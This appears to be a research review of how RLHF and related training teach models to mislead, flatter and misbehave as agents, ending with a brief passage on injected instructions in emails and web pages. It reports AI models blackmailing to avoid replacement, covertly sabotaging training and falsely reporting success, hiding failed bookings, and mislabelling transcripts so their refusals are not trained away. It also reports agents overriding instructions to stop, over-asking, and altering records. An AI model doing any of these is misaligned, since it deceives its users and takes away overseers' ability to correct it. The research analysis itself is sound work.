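*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) began as a plan to build on the experiment. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading task with the general reward, they got a similar result, but the trained model chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions. Even the published starting model chose B 88.5% of the time. They looked for the cause and found two faults.

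The first was that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The model, then, could only guess in most cases. Its accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, and guessing would give 50%.

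The second was that neither reward model was given the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument, so it couldn't check quotations or verify the answer. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions this. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs, with no passage among them, but the text doesn't discuss the omission or its consequences.

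Together, these faults meant the model could improve little except how convincing it sounded. Wen and colleagues had presented their result as a natural product of standard training, whereas researchers in earlier studies had deliberately induced misleading behaviour. Chandna and colleagues argue that the experiment belongs with those earlier studies, because developers would treat both faults as serious bugs.

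The programming experiment had a milder version of this issue. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability even if the model had no tendency to mislead.

### The corrected run

To test their explanation, Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

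The critics also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but brought both faults back, so the model again saw only a shortened passage and the reward model saw none. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the full passage helped. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the result didn't meet the critics' own definition of reward hacking. This fits poorly with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since changing the model and prompts was enough to remove it. Their definition is also narrow. If the reward rises while accuracy stays close to guessing, the model may still be learning to sound right without being right, which was the original concern.

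More importantly, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody measured how often people would approve those wrong answers. Training could make a model more accurate and also make its remaining errors harder to spot. The corrected run casts strong doubt on the claim that accuracy fails to improve, but it gives little evidence on whether evaluators become worse at catching mistakes. Chandna and colleagues also had limited computing resources and did not test corrected versions of the task-specific reward or the programming experiment.

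### The reply and what survives

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long passage either, and that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text. They also said that common training software shortens long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They still describe the behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

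This is a better defence of the reward model than of the shortened passages, because human evaluators' lack of time is no reason to withhold information that the model being trained needs to answer. A reward model that can't check facts resembles a voter who doesn't try to check them, although an evaluator with three minutes can look up one quotation and the reward model couldn't look up any.

One of the original checks also complicates the critics' account, because training on true correctness improved the model's accuracy. That would be surprising if the model could only guess. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model must have found some useful clues, perhaps in the wording of the options. In that case, the reward model's inability to recognise correct answers may have mattered more than the missing text.

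The human results still show that training made a model's errors more convincing to people who had no part in that training, when the model often lacked the information to answer and its reward didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Agents can easily end up in a similar position, for instance when a file fails to load but the user still expects an answer. The experiment no longer supports the claim that well-built RLHF generally has this effect, or that the effect is as large as the table suggests. The programming result has fewer known faults, but it concerns training on a few easy tests rather than on people's ratings.

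Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in released products, but they attribute it to ratings from ordinary users rather than from the paid evaluators used in standard RLHF. Carroll had co-written a study of that danger.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode applies the term "sycophancy" to any model that exploits evaluators' quirks to look better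 without improving its answers, a definition that also covers the invented statistics in the reading experiment.

OpenAI said the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believed that this and other changes, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

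OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison that isolated the new reward, so the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The case does show that approval and quality can diverge in a product that, by OpenAI's figures, 500 million people used each week.

Tests before the release had also failed to stop it. The update did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company put the users' approval ahead of the experts' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. The experts' doubts were human feedback too, so the mistake was less in relying on human feedback than in choosing whose to trust. The experts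 had spent considerable time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, whereas a user pressing a button was rating a single reply.

### How a preference for agreement grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. For prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, they score a reply's agreement as 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. As in Cho and colleagues' analysis of safety, the change depends on a covariance, here between agreement and e^(reward/β) across the starting model's replies. Agreeing replies become more common if the covariance is positive and less common if it is negative.

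Suppose a user insists that a train leaves at 9:00 when it leaves at 8:00, and the starting model agrees in 30% of its replies. If every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correction, training raises the share of agreeing replies to about 54% when β is 1 and to about 76% when β is 0.5. If corrections earn the extra point, the share falls. A model that almost never agrees at the start will hardly change, because training has few agreeing replies to amplify.

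When training is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than corrections. Whether they do depends on how strongly evaluators prefer one to the other, as well as how often. Suppose evaluators compare ten agreeing replies with the same correction. They choose each of the first nine over the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the nine each score about 0.4 points above the correction and the tenth about 4.6 points below it. The agreeing replies therefore earn a slightly lower average reward than the correction, even though evaluators usually prefer them.

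To test how often public reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong answer or an unjustified challenge to a correct one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, but less common on the remaining majority. Even so, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its SFT version.

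The bias may start with the evaluators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's views. Evaluators may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the effect of shared mistakes is strongest when people rate replies to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do. If so, ratings from independent evaluators should produce less sycophantic models, but this remains a conjecture.

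They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from agreeing replies when the user is wrong. In the train example, the penalty would be one point. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting both the user's mistake and the model's agreement, and the model in training might learn to exploit the detector's errors. They don't test this exact correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

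### Approval before and after the outcome

A person who has just read a reply often can't tell whether acting on it will turn out well. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, 200 people rated an adviser immediately and again after learning whether the product met their needs. The adviser trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 afterwards. The adviser trained on simulated outcomes scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so nobody could have identified the better adviser from them. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return their purchase, was 64% with the first adviser and 23% with the second.

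People gave these ratings, but an AI model had supplied the preferences that trained both advisers. The same is true of *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group that examined what the advisers claimed. When the product information didn't cover whether an item had the feature a customer wanted, the starting model claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases, and the model trained on immediate ratings did so in 84.5%. When the information showed that the feature was missing, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

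In those last cases the model had the correct information and contradicted it, whereas in the reading experiment it often lacked the information it needed. The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it considered likely. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between these estimates and the model's claims, rather than confusing the model about the facts. Giving the model more information, which helped so much in the corrected reading experiment, would not fix this problem if the reward still favoured the pleasing answer.

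### From misleading replies to misleading agents

The reading experiment, its correction and the work on sycophancy all concern written replies. The programming evaluators could run the code, but the model wrote each program in one attempt and never ran it. The shopping advisers talked to customers but didn't buy anything. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update also concerns conversation, not tasks the model carried out with tools.

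Williams and Carroll tested a simple agent that users asked to book things, such as flights. The agent called a booking tool that returned an error, but users couldn't see the tool call. They tended to give a thumbs-down when the agent mentioned the error, so training taught it not to mention it. Sometimes the agent said the booking had succeeded. In other cases it ignored the failed call and asked for more details, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

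The train traveller could easily receive the same false confirmation. A shopper who gets bad advice can still decide not to buy, but a traveller who believes they have a ticket has no reason to look for another. This behaviour also differs from the guessing in the reading experiment, because the agent had an error message as direct evidence that the booking had failed.

Language models played the users in this study, and the researchers designed the scenarios to reward deception, so the results don't show how often real ratings would teach an agent to lie. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four kinds of task. Only the booking task involved a tool. Adding more safety data during training did little to prevent the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. Using an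 AI judge to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, although in some cases the models learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

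## Claude 4: chat-based feedback and behaviour in agent tests

The booking agent in Williams and Carroll's study hid its failed calls because users' ratings rewarded this. An agent may also behave badly because its training never covered the situation it faces. Anthropic gives this second explanation for how its 2025 Claude 4 models behaved when acting as agents in fictional companies.

### The blackmail tests

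In the best-known scenario, Anthropic gave each of 16 models the role of Alex, an agent that read a company's email and could send messages without approval. Alex's instructions set the goal of serving American interests. Emails showed that Kyle, a new executive, planned to replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had different goals. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair. The prompt asked the model to think about its next steps but never suggested blackmail.

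Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of 100 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at the same rate, GPT-4.1 in 80% of runs and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail him with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after a small addition to it.

The researchers then varied the scenario to find what triggered the behaviour. When Alex had no assigned goal and the replacement shared the company's priorities, Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 stopped entirely. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. In a separate scenario without a threat, a conflict of goals led every model to leak confidential documents to a competitor in at least some runs. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate only to 37%.

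These models would normally refuse a user who asked for help with blackmail. In the agent tests, nobody asked for anything harmful, and the agent had to reject a harmful way of reaching an ordinary goal. Chat training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests gives it little practice at this.

### Objections to the tests

Anthropic built the scenario to close off other options. The emails implied that staff had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive. The researchers acknowledge that this forced a choice between failure and harm. They also say that a model that reads about an affair next to news of its own shutdown may treat the affair as something it is meant to use. They call this a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the storytelling rule that a gun shown early must later go off.

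The researchers had also tuned the prompts to Claude. One of them, Aengus Lynch, mentioned "iterating hundreds of prompts" to get blackmail from Claude, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* This tuning makes Claude's own blackmail rate hard to interpret. It is less of a problem for the other companies' models, because the researchers had not tuned the prompts to them.

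Some critics object to the whole approach. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with older attempts to teach apes language. It argues that elaborate fictional scenarios encourage the unethical behaviour that researchers then report, and that the field lacks a clear theory of what would count as evidence. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that experiments cannot establish how common such behaviour is in real use. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the work "deeply, offensively unserious". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thinks Nostalgebraist makes very good points but demands far more rigour than usual. He also doubts that current models see through the fiction well enough to invalidate the experiment.

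Anthropic's researchers added a note telling Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it said it was in a test 64.8% of the time and blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of those runs. It said the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those. Anthropic suggests that artificial scenarios may therefore understate the problem. But the note also changed the model's behaviour. Even if every run without a stated verdict had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been about 30%, far below the usual rate. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action.

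The control condition shows that the threat and the conflict of goals caused the blackmail. However, the 96% blackmail rate comes from one carefully tuned scenario, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent in a real office would try blackmail. Anthropic knew of no real cases when it published the tests.

### Three explanations

Anthropic did not at first know why Claude 4 behaved this way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

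- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Other training, such as training for capability, had generalised badly.
- Safety training had left gaps, and in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers now attribute Claude 4's behaviour in agent tests largely to gaps in its alignment training. The vast majority of its alignment data was standard RLHF data from chats, with no tool use. This had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but not for agents. The researchers think the model took the test prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI character in such a story might.

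If so, the model should behave worse when the prompt moves it further from the character that safety training shaped. The researchers tested this by changing the AI's name in a sabotage test set in cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. It still misbehaved quite often as Claude, so losing the familiar character can explain only part of the problem.

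### Changing the training data

The researchers next tried to fix the behaviour, mostly by fine-tuning Sonnet 4 further. Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour was 22% over three tests, in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

To reduce misbehaviour in these tests, the researchers generated similar scenarios and used an AI judge to select about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not misbehave. They then trained Sonnet 4 to imitate those responses, but the misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%.

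Choosing the responses with the reward model from Anthropic's own RLHF worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe this model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in these situations. This is the study's most direct evidence about RLHF, because it suggests that the reward was unreliable for agents, so more training against it might not have helped. However, they give no figure for the result, and the comparison was uneven because the AI judge was instructed to look for exactly this behaviour, while the reward model gave a general score.

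The researchers got much better results by changing how the assistant explained itself. They generated responses using added instructions, such as telling the assistant to work transparently and admit uncertainty, then removed those instructions before training. The responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the harmful option. In one, the agent declined to alter performance data because this would falsify records, and planned to object openly to the unfair way people were using the data. Training on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

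The most efficient dataset consisted of chats and contained no agents. In each chat, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests.

| Training data | Amount | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
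| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | Average of three tests | 22% | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | Average of three tests | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | Average of three tests | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's values, and stories | not stated | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

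Claude wrote the advice responses and then revised each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Training on the unrevised responses was not enough, leaving misbehaviour at 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The results fit this view, but the revision may also have changed the responses' detail, tone or advice, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

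The table's last row comes from different models. The researchers trained a base model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text but discussed Claude's constitution. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of general chats. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Many of the stories portray good mental health, such as handling self-criticism well, but the researchers don't know whether that mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

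A final experiment changed the reinforcement learning environments, most of which contained little besides a harmful request from a user. The researchers kept the requests but added descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the task, and wrote longer and more varied system instructions. Scores on the three tests then improved slightly but significantly faster during training. This suggests that some of the problem was that agent prompts looked unfamiliar. Because the tools and the instructions changed together, the gain can't be credited to the tools alone.

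### Does this identify the cause?

Good examples might suppress blackmail whether it came from pretraining, a badly designed reward or something else, so their success would not necessarily show what caused the blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues argue that a bad reward did not cause the misbehaviour, because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without the special documents. But this run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, which they describe as the ones most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The run therefore gives little evidence about the rest of Claude 4's training, including task rewards, which made search agents less safe in other researchers' experiments.

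The 65% blackmail rate is better evidence for their view. If the model that produced it had received only pretraining and a little general fine-tuning, as in the researchers' similar experiment with stories, then the blackmail did not depend on Anthropic's full reinforcement learning. This would not fully rule out later training as a cause, because the fine-tuning chats came from Anthropic's production training data.

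The advice experiment suggests that the absence of tool use was not the whole problem, since three million tokens of chat nearly solved it. Claude 4's chat data seems to have lacked something else, perhaps examples of reasoning about conflicts between a goal and a rule. Human evaluators could in principle reward such reasoning in an ordinary chat.

Anthropic has also made a stronger claim. According to the blog post *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, the company wrote on social media that the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The blog post argues that the research is only loosely related to this claim. The criticism seems fair, because the experiments show that adding good stories helps but don't show that bad ones caused the blackmail. The model could also have learned about blackmail from stories about people. A direct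 test would be to remove stories about evil AI from the pretraining data and train the model again.

The study is also limited because it is one company's account of its own models, and the experiments mainly used the small and medium-sized ones. Anthropic's production models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards scored near zero on the tests, but results from three scenarios cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a near-zero blackmail rate after Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the tests, yet it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

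### Chat refusals and tool calls in other models

Other researchers have measured more directly how well safety carries over from chat to tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted whether its tool calls were safe. In some cases, models carried out unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models, so the weaker signal does not fully explain them.

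However, chat training can sometimes carry over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. When the models were tested on 296 other harmful behaviours, the rate of harmful tool calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers do not consider text training a reliable safeguard, because they trained each model only once and the same method gave inconclusive results in other models.

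*ClawSafety* (2026) cites Plaut's study of safety training to support the idea that chat safety only partly transfers to agent tasks. The reason given is that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differs between the two settings. This support is indirect, because Plaut's main finding is that safety training on agent tasks survives later training, which doesn't address transfer from chat.

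A developer can also train on agent runs directly. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) describe a method that has the agent plan, check whether the plan is safe, and then act or refuse. The agent learns from comparisons between pairs of whole trajectories. They report up to 50% less harmful behaviour, with performance on harmless tasks as good as before or better. The output comparisons at the core of RLHF can therefore cover actions as well as chat responses, if the person or model comparing them sees the actions.

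### Failures found in 2026

The original blackmail test has become less informative as models have improved on it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, so part of its perfect score apparently depended on recognising the test.

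Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in models from six developers. An AI auditor simulated the people and tools in each scenario, and another AI model classified the results, usually over 20 runs per model. With so few runs, the estimates are imprecise. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 16%, using the researchers' method for calculating 95% confidence intervals.

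One scenario placed the agent in an AI company that planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent had already objected, and the project lead had overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a key file with zeros, so the training ran but did not have its intended effect. Gemini then reported success and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. It sabotaged the project covertly in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in 8 more. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

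Another scenario tested whether agents would help a founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself while closing his company. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. A model can therefore fail by obeying too readily or by enforcing rules without authority. Refusing to continue would have avoided both failures, but training against one might encourage the other.

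In a simulated Anthropic office, Claude Opus 4.5 found evidence that the company had overstated a model's safety. Managers told it to drop the matter, and its attempt to email outside auditors was blocked. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. Agents rarely sent confidential information outside the company on their own, and Opus 4.7 did so most often, in 3 of 20 runs.

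The last failure affects AI feedback itself. Lynch and colleagues had models judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The judge only had to say whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train away such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said they would use the "compliant" ones instead, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%.

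Stricter labelling rules reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but in 75.6% of calls it then gave no valid label, mostly because it refused to choose. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of calls under the original rules. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is a better judge in general, because the researchers had selected transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. But developers who replace human evaluators with AI judges can't assume that the labels depend only on the work under review. Kutasov and colleagues used AI models to filter and write their training data.

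All of these incidents took place in simulations. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so they warn against using the failure rates to rank models or predict behaviour in real use.

### Why safe behaviour may transfer less well

Anthropic's explanation implies that better training data can close the gap. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that part of the difficulty is inherent in safety, because how to do a task safely can depend on the task's details in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

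A small change in a task can change the right action. In the train booking, suppose the cheapest ticket costs 64 pounds and the user lowers the limit from 65 pounds to 63. An agent that ignores limits does the same thing in both cases, but a careful agent has to switch from buying the ticket to asking the user.

Slutzky and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input:

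Lip(f) = maximum of (distance between f(Q₁) and f(Q₂)) / (distance between Q₁ and Q₂)

In their theory, Q describes a task for a simple mechanical system, and f(Q) is the best controller for that task. Functions with a large Lipschitz constant are generally harder to learn from a limited set of examples. The unsafe controller ignores disturbances, while the safe one performs as well as possible under the worst disturbance. Under certain technical conditions, they prove that

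Lip(safe) ≥ a³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(unsafe)

‖A‖ measures how strongly the system's current state carries over to the next step, ‖B‖ measures the effect of the controller's actions, and R sets the penalty for acting. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how these quantities align. If a, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the safe controller is at least 1.7 times as sensitive when ‖A‖ is 0.1. When ‖A‖ is 0.25, the lower bound falls to 0.67 times, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is more sensitive. In simulations, though, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem's conditions failed.

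The researchers then trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher and tested them on new tasks. The table shows how far each agent's actions were from its teacher's. The scales differ between settings, so only figures within the same setting are comparable.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mechanical system | Unsafe | 1.4 | 33.8 |
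| Simple mechanical system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe (avoids dangerous areas) | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Language-model agent | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The language-model agent, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, worked with customer records in a simulated web browser. It learned to copy GPT-5.2, which was prompted with or without safety rules. With the rules, GPT-5.2 warned the user about invalid email addresses, for example, and did not save personal information without telling the user. The agent copied both versions of GPT-5.2 about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its error rose by 57% if it had learned from the version with safety rules and by 7% if it had learned from the version without them.

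Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more safety training on a subset of tasks may not be enough and that the field needs fundamentally different approaches. Their evidence for language models comes from one very small model, and they studied only imitation, not reinforcement learning or human comparisons. Still, Sonnet 4.5 fits the pattern, behaving well in scenarios like those in its training and less well elsewhere.

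The advice experiment is harder to reconcile with their conclusion, because training on chats improved behaviour in very different agent tests. This is possibly because the advice explained why an action was wrong, and the same explanation can apply to many tasks. Slutzky and colleagues' student copied only the teacher's commands. Training a second student on the same commands and the teacher's reasons for them would test whether explanations help safe behaviour carry over to other tasks.

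## Acting within what was asked: questions, competing instructions and limits of authority

When the cheapest train costs 64 pounds and the user has set a limit of 63, a careful agent stops and asks. To do so reliably, it must judge when a question is worth the delay, tell the user's instructions apart from text on the ticket site, and treat the limit as binding even when ignoring it would get the job done. A rater comparing two single replies sees little of this, but some of the best-known cases of agents overstepping have better explanations than this gap in the preference signal.

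### Why a guess can beat a question

The train traveller never said whether the 80 pounds had to cover the journey home. An agent might assume that it doesn't and propose the 64-pound ticket, or it might ask. An evaluator comparing the two replies sees a finished plan and a question that proposes no train. If the evaluator makes the same assumption as the agent, or doesn't notice it, the evaluator prefers the plan. The benefit of asking would appear only in a later reply, which hasn't been written yet.

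Suppose 60% of users who write this mean the outward journey only. A correct booking is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and answering a question costs the user 0.1. Guessing then earns 0.6 on average and asking earns 0.9. In general, asking pays when

chance of a wrong guess × loss from a wrong guess > cost of the question

If 95% of users mean the outward journey, the left side falls to 0.05 and the agent should guess. But if a wrong guess also wastes a non-refundable ticket and the loss rises to 3, the left side is 0.15 and the agent should ask. When a chatbot guesses wrong, the user usually only has to send one more message, so a habit of guessing may suit chat but be bad for an agent with a payment tool.

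Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that ordinary RLHF discourages questions because it rewards each reply by itself. They instead reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation:

reward for a reply = average score of the whole conversation, over simulated continuations

score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final document, program or answer with a reference. The second term penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot, and λ sets how fast the penalty grows towards its maximum of 1. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a goal and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The researchers used these scores to train Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, PPO and DPO. The method corrects a weakness of human feedback without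 needing human ratings.

In one of their examples, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama model immediately wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The user objected, but the final program was still wrong. The trained model first asked which splitting method to use and how to handle errors, and its program passed every test.

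The researchers then scored the two opening replies in several ways. A language model judging helpfulness rated the guess higher because it looked more complete. A reward for task success gave both replies 0, since one contained wrong code and the other contained none. Rewards that included the next two or three turns strongly favoured the question. One example with an AI judge can't show how often human evaluators would make the same choice, but it shows how a reasonable rating of the next reply can favour the worse one.

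The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained with DPO on its own simulated conversations. Higher is better except for conversation length.

| Measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: pass rate (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
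| Mathematics: correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Documents: length (thousand tokens) | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% relative to the prompted model, but that model's scores were low, so the absolute gains are 1.8 to 4 points. The jump in interactivity is less impressive than it looks, because the reward included a language model's rating of interactivity.

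The trained model also learned to ask unnecessary questions. On a set of conversational questions unlike its training tasks, it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4% for the original model. It did ask for clarification on more of the ambiguous ones, 52.8% compared with 16.3% for the original.

In a study, 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Prompting the original model to ask questions worked less well. People took about 6% longer with that version than with the unprompted one, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

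These participants started with only a rough idea of what to write, which is when questions help most. The assistant also had no tools, so the study doesn't show whether this training would make an agent ask before an irreversible step.

How much an agent should ask also depends on the user. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 31 preference settings, such as wanting to confirm every step or wanting a fast pace. Language models play users who reveal a preference through the way they write but never state it. The agents work on tool-calling tasks adapted from BFCL. The researchers also treat the agents' confirmations and explanations as tool calls, which lets them compare an agent's interactions with the pattern each kind of user would want.

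AI judges then rate the experience from 1 to 5 on seven scales. Agents that took account of preferences scored 7.6% higher on average, with gains ranging from 3.6% for Kimi K2 to 11.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Correlations between the judges' ratings and people's ranged from 0.52 to 0.78, so the judges are a usable but rough substitute for real users.

This variety causes a problem for a reward model that has no information about which user it is scoring for. If 60% of evaluators find confirmations annoying, the model learns to score confirmations slightly lower, and training makes them rarer for the other 40% as well. An agent could adapt its manner to each user, as the PrefIx agents did, but a user's preferences about manner don't determine what the agent is permitted to do. For example, a traveller who finds confirmations tiresome hasn't agreed to let the agent spend more money.

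### Whose instructions count

An agent that reads email and web pages encounters many requests that the user didn't make. A colleague's message might end with "please send this to the whole team", or a booking page might include an instruction to add insurance before paying. The model receives this text and the user's own messages as one sequence of tokens, in which only the formatting marks who wrote what. Its learned tendency to treat text as a request is useful for the user's messages but causes trouble when the text comes from someone else.

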